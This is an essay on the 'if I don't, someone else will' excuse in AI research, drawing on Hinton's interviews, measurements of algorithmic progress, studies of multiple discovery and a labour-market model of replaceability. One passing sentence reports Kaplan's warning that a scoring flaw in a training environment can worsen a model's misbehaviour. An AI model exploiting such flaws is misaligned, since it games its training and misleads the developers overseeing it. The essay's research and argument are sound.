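# Small Contributions and the "Someone Else Would Do It" Excuse in AI Research

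## What the excuse says

Some people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it may do great harm. When they are asked why they build it anyway, a familiar answer is "if I don't do it, someone else will". This answer is the replacement excuse when a person uses it to reduce or remove responsibility. The excuse is much older than AI. In AI research, it tends to come with the claims that any one person's part was small and that the technology was coming regardless.

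Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, gave a well-known instance of the excuse. He took up neural networks, mathematical systems that learn skills from data, as a graduate student in 1972. In 2012 he and two of his students in Toronto, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that taught itself to identify common objects in photographs, and chatbots such as ChatGPT grew out of that line of work. Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023. Metz (2023), in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, reported that part of him now regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". The New York Times published the interview on 1 May 2023. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, set the remark beside the worry that prompted it, which was that Hinton could not see how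 to keep bad actors from using AI for bad things.

"Normal excuse" is an odd phrase for Hinton to use in his own defence, because it concedes that there is something to excuse. "Console" also suggests comfort more than proof. Hinton said much the same to Lazarus, of *The Spectator*, while Sutskever was still chief scientist at OpenAI. This time he called it "the standard excuse", said that he did not really have regrets, and added, as a separate reason, that the benefits of AI had looked great until very recently.

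His later statements rely more on what he knew at the time. In October 2024, after his Nobel Prize in Physics was announced, The Jordan Times quoted him as saying "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again", though he also worried about where the technology was heading. He repeated the sentence at a press conference in Stockholm on 7 December. There, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), he denied having any "guilty regret", which he explained as regret for doing something you knew you shouldn't do. He did wish he had thought about safety earlier.

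A year later, Hinton estimated how much his own work had mattered. TMTPost's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (2025) dates the conversation to 8 December 2025, at the T-EDGE technology conference. In the transcript, in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he compares himself with Newton and Einstein, without whom things would have been "delayed a lot". He thought his own absence might have delayed things "a week or two". He said many others were working on similar ideas, "and so I don't feel that guilty".

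In January 2026 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it made him "very sad" to have put his life into something now so dangerous. Tom's Guide's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’s’ warnings about AI are getting serious attention* also carried the remark. In October 2026 Alpañés (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* that he admitted regretting the work to some extent. Hinton's distinction between kinds of regret reconciles most of these statements, which sound inconsistent together. He is sorry about how things are turning out but does not think that he did wrong.

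That position rests on two defences, ignorance and the replacement excuse. In the Nobel organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded on 6 December 2024, Hinton explained that he had always thought superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) was a long way off and that people could worry about it later. Ignorance, if it is honest and reasonable, can excuse a person whose work made a decisive difference. The replacement excuse is supposed to help even a person who knew exactly what they were doing.

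Suppose someone now joins a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) to do capabilities research, which makes AI models more able rather than safer. If they already believe that the models may do great harm, they can't plead ignorance as Hinton did. They then have to rely much more heavily than he did on the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway.

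### Three claims in one remark

People use "somebody else would have" to make at least three different claims, and Hinton has said things that point towards each of them.

The incrementality claim is that one researcher's contribution to AI progress is too small to matter. Hinton comes close to making it in the T-EDGE conversation, where he says that many people developed AI together and that the media's habit of crediting a discovery to one person is nearly always nonsense in science.

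The replaceability claim is that if one researcher had not done a piece of work, another would have done it at about the same time. This is the literal meaning of the 2023 remark, with "a week or two" as the estimated difference in timing.

The inevitability claim is that the technology will arrive whatever any person, company or group of them does. In May 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, Hinton called a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic" and said that if the United States stopped, "China wouldn't". The remark about China concerns a stop by one country and leaves open what would happen if both stopped. Inevitability also requires that no joint stop is possible, and Hinton added that claim when he told Lazarus that he saw no chance whatsoever of a pause. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview of 6 October 2026, reports that he still thought AI would not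 stop, because it is already too valuable in science, medicine and education and the economic interests behind it are too strong. He wanted a rule that developers must prove a model safe before release, as drug companies must with a new medicine.

These claims are easy to confuse. TMTPost's own news report confuses them when it introduces the "week or two" remark by saying that Hinton called his contribution "only incremental". Hinton had said that others would soon have made the same contribution, which could be true of an enormous one.

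A hypothetical example shows how these claims differ. Suppose Ines, a capabilities researcher at a frontier lab, finds a trick that cuts the cost of training a model by 0.1%. It comes from an obscure corner of mathematics that nobody else in the field knows, so without her, nobody would have found it for a decade. Suppose also that the governments of the countries with frontier labs could halt the training of such models by agreement. The incrementality claim is then true, or as true as it ever gets. The replaceability claim is false, since nobody else was ready to do what Ines did, and so is the inevitability claim, since the governments could stop the training.

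Suppose instead that Ines's method cuts the cost of training by 90%, and that a rival lab independently finds the same method four days later. The governments can still call a halt. Her contribution is large, but the field would have had the method that same week without her. Her being replaceable also doesn't make the technology inevitable. Either lab could have supplied the method without the other, but the two labs together, or the governments, could have kept it from being used.

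In the remaining case, Ines makes the large discovery and has no rival, and no agreement among governments would ever hold. Without her, the field would have taken a slower route and needed six more years, but it would have got there whatever anyone did. Only the inevitability claim is true here, and it does little to excuse her, because she brought the technology forward by six years. Those years could matter a great deal. Hinton himself complained at T-EDGE that AI is coming faster than he and others expected, and that "we may not have enough time" to work out how to live with it. On that view, much of what is at stake depends on when the technology arrives, which the inevitability claim doesn't address.

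"Many of us did it together" is no evidence for "someone else would have done it". In the 1980s, Hinton and Terry Sejnowski developed the theory of Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network that learns from examples. They shared the credit, but Hinton told the Nobel interviewers that neither of them would have had the theory without talking to the other. When collaborators need one another like this, their shared work can even be evidence that someone else would not have done it.

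In the same T-EDGE conversation, Hinton also recalled that perhaps a hundred people in the world worked on such ideas twenty or forty years ago, compared with hundreds of thousands now. Most of their colleagues elsewhere in computer science thought the approach was hopeless. It seems unlikely that a field that small always had someone else within "a week or two" of doing what Hinton did. The estimate seems more plausible for a researcher today than for Hinton, though the number of researchers alone isn't enough to settle either case.

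### The excuse as an argument

Written out, the replacement excuse has two premises and a conclusion:

1. My work made no difference to the harm.
2. One is responsible only for the difference one makes.
3. Therefore I am not responsible.

The first premise is factual and the second is moral. "Responsible" here means open to blame, which is more than having played some causal part. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

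The factual premise is about counterfactual difference, the gap between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened if they hadn't. If Ines's method appears on 1 March and would have appeared on 5 March without her, her counterfactual difference is having the method available four days earlier, plus whatever results from that. Hinton's "week or two" is an estimate of the same kind of difference for a whole career.

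None of the three claims implies that a person's work makes no difference at all. A tiny contribution is still a contribution, and replacing someone promptly still causes a short delay. A technology that is bound to arrive may arrive sooner or later, and be developed more or less carefully. Getting from "hardly any difference" to "none" therefore needs a separate argument. Hinton does not go that far. He says that he doesn't feel "that guilty" and that his absence would not have made "much difference", which suggests a weaker version of the excuse, in which responsibility shrinks in proportion to the difference made. This version is easier to believe, but it clears people less completely, because a small fraction of a very large harm may itself be large.

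The moral premise that people answer only for the difference they make limits credit as well as blame. Under it, a scientist whose rival was four days behind deserves almost no credit for the discovery. Hinton is fairly consistent about this. He plays down both his credit and his guilt, and he told the Nobel interviewers that Sejnowski could easily have been the third person named in the prize. But a researcher who accepts the bonus and the authorship, and mentions being replaceable only when the subject is harm, should explain why the premise applies only to blame.

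Philosophers and lawyers distinguish an excuse from a justification. People who justify an act argue that it was right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. People who excuse it accept that it was wrong but argue that whoever did it deserves less blame, or none. People use "someone else would do it" in both ways. "Nothing is lost if I do it, so I may as well" is an attempted justification, while "I shouldn't have, but it would have happened anyway" is an excuse in the strict sense.

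Frontier labs often make a different argument, that it is better for a careful developer to get there first. This is a justification, and it depends on the developer making things better. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reported on 20 November that Hinton was not convinced by Anthropic's version, that the company should carry on in case China gets there first. Even if the argument is sound, a researcher cannot combine it with the claim that their work changes nothing.

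Blame for the past also differs from duties for the future. Blame depends on what a person did and what they knew, or should have known, at the time, while a duty for the future concerns what they ought to do given what they know now. Hinton separates the two in practice. He rejects blame for his research, and at T-EDGE he described his mission as warning people about the risks of AI. Someone still working in a lab who uses the excuse is saying "someone else will" rather than "someone else would have". This is a forecast, and they have an interest in it being true. If it is wrong, they can still act differently, whereas Hinton can only change how he judges himself for research he has already done.

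All of this assumes that AI causes harm, or at least risks it. People who expect AI to be beneficial have nothing to excuse, and they may be glad that their work brought it closer. Hinton says he was in that position for most of his career. But nobody needs to be sure of disaster for the question to arise. According to the headline of Alpañés's article, Hinton put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 1%; a month later he told Kennedy that there was "a significant chance" of it. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of losing everyone has an expected effect (the size of each possible effect multiplied by its probability, then summed) of eighty million deaths.

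We start with the factual premise because, if it is false of AI research, the excuse fails as it stands and we don't need to settle what responsibility requires. We then test the moral premise by considering a researcher who is right that someone else would have done the work just as soon.

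## How much of AI progress comes from small advances

To test the claim that AI progress is incremental, we need to measure progress and divide the credit for it among the people who made it. Researchers can measure progress only roughly. Dividing the credit is harder because advances in AI depend on one another, and more data would only partly solve that problem.

### How researchers measure progress

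AI models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power, and partly because people find better methods, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Researchers measure this progress by comparing how much computing power it takes to reach the same level of performance in different years. For example, Hinton and his two students built AlexNet, an image-recognition network, in 2012. By 2019, a developer could match its performance with a forty-fourth of the computing power, according to Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020).

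Anson Ho and others did the same for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. Parker Whitfill argued a year later that the true figure might be a tenth of that.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a newer estimate. They first had to deal with a practical problem. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, often become too easy within months, so no single test covers many years. They took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted a statistical model that puts every AI model and every benchmark on one scale. Then they related a model's capability C to the computing power F that went into training it:

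C = k log F + b

Here k is how fast capability rises with computing power, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the methods stay the same within a family. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This number is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold one depending on the family.

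Ines, the hypothetical researcher, cut the cost of training by 0.1%. If the whole field cuts that cost sixfold each year, her contribution equals about five hours of the field's progress. Plenty of real work is probably about that size, and people who call their part small presumably mean something like this.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. According to a Chinese account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan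 still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need so much of it for experiments.

If Kaplan is right, capabilities researchers can't easily attribute the progress to bigger computers, because researchers as a group account for a large part of it. But none of these numbers shows how the progress divides among them. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, algorithmic progress is usually measured as a residual, meaning that researchers work out how much of the gain in capability comes from extra computing power and count the rest as algorithmic. The residual combines the effects of new kinds of network, cleaner training text and many small fixes.

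### A few large steps

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. If many small advances produced it, removing them from a modern model one at a time should show each one's effect, and those effects should multiply to something near the total.

Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern language model of 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They swapped one component at a time for an older equivalent and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same error. An older way of encoding word order raised the requirement by 44%, and an older optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, raised it by 67%. The largest increase, 87%, came from restoring the older position of the step that keeps the network's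 internal signals within range. Replacing a newer mathematical function inside the network raised the requirement by 17%, and the choice of schedule for slowing down the training made less than 5% difference. Even after adding generous estimates from other papers for things they hadn't tested, such as better data, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by looking at larger scales. Before 2017 the leading language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time and carry a running memory forward. A transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, compares the words in a passage directly with one another. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. As computing power C grew, the avoidable part of the error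 shrank faster for transformers, in proportion to C^−0.093, than for LSTMs, in proportion to C^−0.067.

The small difference between the exponents means that the transformer's lead keeps growing with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the scale of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. But when Gundlach and colleagues undid four of the refinements made to the transformer since 2017, the exponent barely changed (0.089), so those refinements help by roughly the same modest factor at every size.

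One other change also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, and colleagues published a rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the rule devoted too little computing power to training text, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show this. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction contributed a factor of 3.7 by 2023, if developers had been following the old rule, which is unclear for many models.

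These are their estimates for the computing power of a notable model in 2023, relative to an LSTM:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| The Chinchilla correction | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360x | 100% |

Efficiency gains multiply, so each change's share of progress is measured on a logarithmic scale, where two successive tenfold gains each count for half of a hundredfold gain. On that scale, two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress comes from many small advances.

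The totals are much less certain than the ranking. The experiments stopped at about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power of 2023, so the factor of 352 depends on extending two curves far beyond the measurements. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the curves to their measured values at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes still made up most of the progress in every version.

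A more serious worry is that Gundlach and colleagues left many techniques untested. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online reply to an argument that relied on their experiments, lists many of these in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. Those models all came out after 2023, when the study's coverage ends, so they don't contradict its account of the earlier decade, but they make it risky to assume that progress since then has been just as concentrated. Gundlach and colleagues' own total also falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, and they say many small innovations may account for part of the gap.

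Some small advances don't show up in such measurements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of engineers who keep growing numbers of ever faster chips busy. If a company uses the same percentage of its chips' capacity as last year, but on a far bigger system, its measured algorithmic progress from that work is zero. Yet it couldn't have trained the bigger model without the engineers. Gundlach and colleagues therefore show that efficiency gains are concentrated, but not that a few people did most of the work.

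### Smooth curves and sudden steps

People often take smooth progress as a sign of many small contributions. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, where most advances were small and added up to fairly steady progress.

But one invention can also produce a smooth curve. Suppose nobody discovers anything after the transformer and its main refinements, but developers spend more on computing power every year. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so a researcher who uses the LSTM as the baseline will record efficiency gains of about 63% a year, by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, for as long as spending keeps rising. The same models will show no progress if the baseline is an ordinary transformer.

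The choice of baseline may also affect how progress looks to the people making it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Compared with a model only a few months old, nearly every advance will look small, including the later gains from an old and very large advance.

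Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, has brought at least one more large advance since 2023. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. A measure based only on pretraining misses that improvement. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining.

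### The transformer as a case

If any advance in recent AI counts as a decisive discovery, it is the transformer. Eight researchers working at Google introduced it in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*.

Many of the transformer's parts already existed. The central one is attention, which a network uses to determine which other words matter for interpreting a given word. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a translation network in 2014. The shortcuts that let signals skip layers came from work on image recognition in 2015. In 2016, Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton introduced layer normalisation, which keeps the signals within range.

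The new step in "Attention Is All You Need" was to remove the word-by-word memory that earlier language networks had relied on and use attention alone. The paper's network also made several attention comparisons side by side. Without the word-by-word memory, a transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, which suits chips that perform many operations in parallel.

According to a footnote in the paper, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing the old memory with attention, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first models, and Noam Shazeer proposed the form of attention they used. The others built, tuned and tested many versions and wrote much of the software. The authors state that they contributed equally and that their names are listed in random order.

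Later researchers replaced the original way of encoding word order, moved the normalisation step and found better optimisers. Many recent models also split parts of the network into specialised sections and use only a few of them for any given word. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 of these sections in a layer and uses eight at a time, plus one more that is always on.

Reports on finished products have the longest lists of contributors. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 lists roughly 280 people, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000. Many of them worked on data, chips, testing or safety, so these are not counts of capabilities researchers. Still, one of 3,000 contributors may well feel that their part was about a three-thousandth, and the incrementality claim gets much of its appeal from this kind of division. But the number of contributors doesn't show that their parts were equal,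 or what the product would have been like without any one of them.

The transformer shows how hard the division is to make. Its advantage over the LSTM was about eightfold in the smallest comparison above and 352-fold at the scale of 2023. The advantage grew because other people built faster chips, raised money and trained larger models, with no further work by the transformer's eight authors. Those people got much more for their money because the transformer existed, so both groups can fairly claim most of the extra gain.

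### Why credit doesn't add up

Suppose improvement A alone makes training an AI model twice as efficient, and improvement B alone makes it three times as efficient. The two work so well together that a developer who uses both gets a 12x gain, rather than the 6x one might expect from multiplying their separate gains.

How much of that gain is due to A depends on whether A comes before or after B. If A comes first, it raises efficiency from 1 to 2, a 2x gain. If B is already in place, A raises efficiency from 3 to 12, a 4x gain. Likewise, B gives a 3x gain if it comes first and 6x if it comes last. Multiplying the "first" values gives 6x, half the real gain of 12x, and multiplying the "last" values gives 24x, twice the real gain.

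Gundlach and colleagues found the same overshoot in practice. Multiplying their separate estimates, including the one for the move from LSTM to transformer, predicted a gain of 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x. A removal experiment takes one component out of a finished model, so it measures how much that component adds when the others are already in place. They compare this to putting a Model T Ford engine into a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than it did in the Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't fit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

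The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such gains in 1953. One lists every order in which the contributions could have arrived, works out what each contribution adds in each order, and takes the average. Here there are only two orders. Since the gains multiply, we average on a logarithmic scale, which means multiplying the two values and taking the square root:

- A is worth √(2 × 4), or about 2.8x.
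- B is worth √(3 × 6), or about 4.2x.

These multiply to exactly 12x. On the logarithmic scale, A gets about 42% of the credit and B about 58%. This division, called the Shapley value, always adds up to the total and gives equal credit to contributions that add the same amount in every combination.

Using it on real research requires knowing what every possible combination of contributors would have achieved. The eight authors of the transformer paper form 256 combinations, including the one with nobody in it. For 3,000 people, the number of combinations has more than 900 digits. Nobody can rerun history with even one author missing, so any exact figure for a person's share of AI progress is a guess about how the contributions fit together.

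Such guesses can differ a lot, even when people agree on most of the facts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI itself was responsible for 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that faster researchers would have given the company a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments. When he counts that computing power separately, AI's share falls below half. His model multiplies labour and computing power, so the usefulness of each depends on how much there is of the other. How much credit AI gets therefore depends on whether one also credits it with the purchases it prompted.

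The factual premise of the replacement excuse is about the difference a person makes, so we should test it with their marginal contribution rather than their fair share. The marginal contribution is what one more person's work adds given what everyone else is already doing. If B is in place and nobody else would find A, then A's inventor makes a difference of 4x, even though their Shapley value is only 2.8x. Likewise, if A is in place and nobody else would find B, then B's inventor makes a difference of 6x, which is also more than their share. When advances depend on one another, everyone's marginal contribution can be larger than their share. It can also be smaller. If two improvements do the same job, each adds little once the other is in place, and if a rival is about to make the same discovery, the difference may last only a few days.

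### "No single decisive discovery"

Hinton has good reason to say that crediting a discovery to one person is nearly always nonsense. Even the transformer came from eight people who built on parts that others had made, and its value then depended on the work of thousands more.

One contribution among many can still be large. Suppose we generously credit the eight authors with the whole 352-fold gain and divide it equally on the logarithmic scale. Each of them then gets a factor of about 2.1, which is roughly the gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate the whole field made in an average year between 2012 and 2023.

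Most people at a frontier lab have done nothing comparable, and the incrementality claim is probably true of them in that each contributes a tiny share of the total. Whether that share is too small to matter depends on how large the total harm is and how the harm changes with each contribution.

A small piece of work can also do harm out of proportion to what it adds to progress. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules that a model practises on, and building one is ordinary, incremental work. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that a scoring flaw in even one environment could worsen a model's misbehaviour under heavy training, and he linked some recent incidents to faulty environments.

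Researchers deciding what to work on next also don't yet know whether their contribution will be small. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an advance whose benefits grow with scale may look modest in the small experiments where people first try it. Suppose that of every thousand research projects, 999 improve efficiency by 0.1% and one improves it tenfold, and that nobody can tell them apart beforehand. Almost everyone who says afterwards that their project was tiny will be right. But the average gain per project, on a logarithmic scale, is about 0.33%, more than three times the typical gain, and most of it comes from the one tenfold improvement.

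## Would someone else have done it, and how soon?

A researcher whose project turns out to be the rare tenfold improvement can't call their part small, but they can still say that somebody else would soon have found the same thing. The strength of this replaceability claim depends on how likely someone else was to do the work, whether they would have taken days or decades, and how much of it they would have done.

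"Soon" also conflates how long somebody else would take to make the discovery with how far behind the field would be in the meantime. Ines's 0.1% saving is worth about five hours of the field's progress, and nobody else would have found it for a decade, so without her the field would have run about five hours late for ten years. Her 90% saving is worth about fifteen months of progress at the same sixfold annual rate, but her rival was only four days behind, so without her the field would have been about fifteen months behind for four days and then caught up. A researcher's absence puts the field far behind for a long time only if their contribution is both large and hard for others to replace.

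### Discoveries made more than once

Historians of science know many cases of two people making the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents at nearly the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases, which sociologists call multiples.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. On this view, a discovery usually looks unique because its publication stopped everyone else who was on the way to it. According to Brooke, a historian of science, one of Merton's more plausible arguments for this is that scientists would have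 little reason to worry so much about being first if nobody else were close.

Merton did not think this made every discovery inevitable. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he pointed out that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others were trying. He warned funding bodies that wanted to eliminate duplicate research that if they cut the number of people working on a problem, its solution "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". He also thought that others would eventually make a scientific genius's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of lesser scientists to do so. There may therefore be no single person who would have done the same work.

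Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's idea on a much larger scale, using a database of over 40 million journal articles. They looked for papers that displaced their most-cited predecessor, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper instead of the old one. If several papers displaced the same predecessor, Li and colleagues treated them as multiples. Across 12,564 highly cited papers, they found a long-tailed distribution, in which a few discoveries have many co-discoverers and most have few. Merton's 264 cases show the same pattern, as do 1,434 that Dean Simonton collected over a decade. If every discovery had the same independent chance of a duplicate, the numbers would cluster much more closely around the average.

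Li and colleagues' method can't establish their conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. Two papers may displace the same predecessor even if neither could have replaced the other. One of their examples is DNA's double helix, which they credit to Watson and Crick and, independently, to Franklin and Gosling. Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data, so they are a poor example of what one team would have done without the other. Li and colleagues also start from breakthroughs that happened, so they learn nothing about those that nobody made. The replaceability claim is mostly about timing, and they accept that funding and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs come.

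### How often someone else is close behind

A list of duplicated discoveries shows that duplication is possible, but not how common it is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that also tried to count the discoveries nobody duplicated.

The best data come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They normally deposit a finished model in an archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used deposits from 1999 to 2017 to find teams that had finished the same work before learning that another team had beaten them. Clancy reports that about 2.9% of the proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Most of the beaten teams still published, and their papers received only about 20% fewer citations than the winners'.

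An older survey points to a similar rate. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. 63% said yes, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. People are on average about halfway through a project, so Clancy doubles this to about 2.5% per project. Patents suggest a far lower rate. From 1998 to 2014, the US patent office ruled on 1,329 disputes between rival inventors, while inventors filed millions of successful applications. Clancy puts the share at 0.02%.

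Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If somebody else has a chance h of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has published it after n years is (1 − h)^n. With h at 2 to 3%, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after twenty years is 54% to 67%. With h at 10%, it falls to 12%.

Important discoveries are probably duplicated more often, because more people look for them. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins with several discoverers averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Clancy concludes that science has a lot of redundancy in its main trunk and much less in "the branches and twigs". The ideas that someone else is least likely to find are those whose importance nobody sees until afterwards. An advance that matters enormously at scale can look modest in a small experiment, as the transformer did.

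All these counts have a selection problem. Once a discovery is public, the people best able to make it independently read about it and move on, so duplication may be rare even when many others could have made the discovery. The counts can also err the other way, because nobody can list the discoveries that everyone missed. Wars help with the first problem because they can keep one group of scientists from learning what another has found.

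During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. Mathematics in the Soviet Union and the United States also diverged during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems. But Clancy says the end of that separation did not obviously transform the quality of mathematics, perhaps because the most important results had already reached the other side or both sides had found them.

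Economists have also studied what happens to a field when its leading scientist dies. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientist lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, but people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. An earlier study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found that after 112 such scientists died, their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

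The newcomers did different work, some of it better, rather than the work the dead scientist would have done a few weeks earlier. But for someone who fears that AI is advancing too quickly, different work that advances the field just as much fully replaces the original. The evidence from these deaths therefore supports the "someone else would do it" excuse more than it would seem to if we looked only for identical discoveries.

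### Close finishes in machine learning

Machine learning has its own multiples. Backpropagation, one of the field's central methods, works out how to adjust each connection in a neural network to reduce the network's errors. Paul Werbos described it in a 1974 dissertation, Yann LeCun and David Parker each arrived at it in 1985, and David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known account in 1986. By then, Werbos's dissertation had been available for more than ten years with little effect. Merton noted that scientists often overlook a published discovery until someone makes it again. A second discoverer can therefore matter even when the first made the discovery long before.

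The gap was shorter for the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, in Amsterdam, posted their paper on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra, at DeepMind, posted theirs 27 days later. Neither group could have done the whole project in 27 days, so each would probably have produced the method without the other.

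In January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released reports on the same day about training models to reason at length by rewarding them for correct answers. If either company had not done this work, the other clearly still would have. But OpenAI had released a model that reasoned in this way four months earlier, without publishing the details of its method. DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore knew the approach could work, which is valuable to know when experiments are expensive. We can infer from the four-month gap how quickly rivals could follow OpenAI, but not how long they would have taken if OpenAI had never done it.

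People at frontier labs often judge how replaceable they are by how quickly competitors catch up, but some of that speed comes from having someone to follow. On the other hand, labs now keep many methods secret, so teams elsewhere keep looking for things a rival has already found. Duplication is therefore probably more common than published papers suggest.

Many people in capabilities research are also chasing the same visible targets, such as cheaper training and higher benchmark scores, so the field probably resembles the crowded proteins more than an average scientific project. It is therefore plausible that someone else would soon make the next obvious improvement, but much less plausible that someone else would soon develop an approach that most of the field thinks is hopeless.

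### When a researcher leaves a job

Many people who use the replacement excuse are talking about a job rather than a discovery. If they turned it down, the lab would hire the next candidate. Economists can estimate how much of the work would then go undone, using the supply and demand curves they use for other markets.

Suppose a field employs N equally good researchers and one of them withdraws. The shortage raises pay by a small fraction p. Higher pay attracts new people and leads employers to offer fewer jobs. The supply elasticity, s, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when pay rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, d, is the percentage by which the number of jobs falls for the same raise.

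The rise in pay therefore brings in spN people and eliminates dpN jobs. The market balances again when these two effects together make up for the one person who left:

spN + dpN = 1

So pN = 1/(s + d), and the number of jobs lost is

net loss rate = d / (s + d)

With a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 1.5, the net loss rate is 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5), or a quarter. On average, when four people withdraw, three are replaced and one job's worth of work is not done.

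The results make sense in the extreme cases. No work is lost if a lab has a fixed number of posts and will pay whatever it takes to fill them (d is zero), or if any number of equally good people would come for a tiny rise in pay (s is enormous). All the work is lost if nobody else can do it (s is zero), or if employers hire everyone who meets their standard at the going rate, since the person who left wasn't keeping anyone out.

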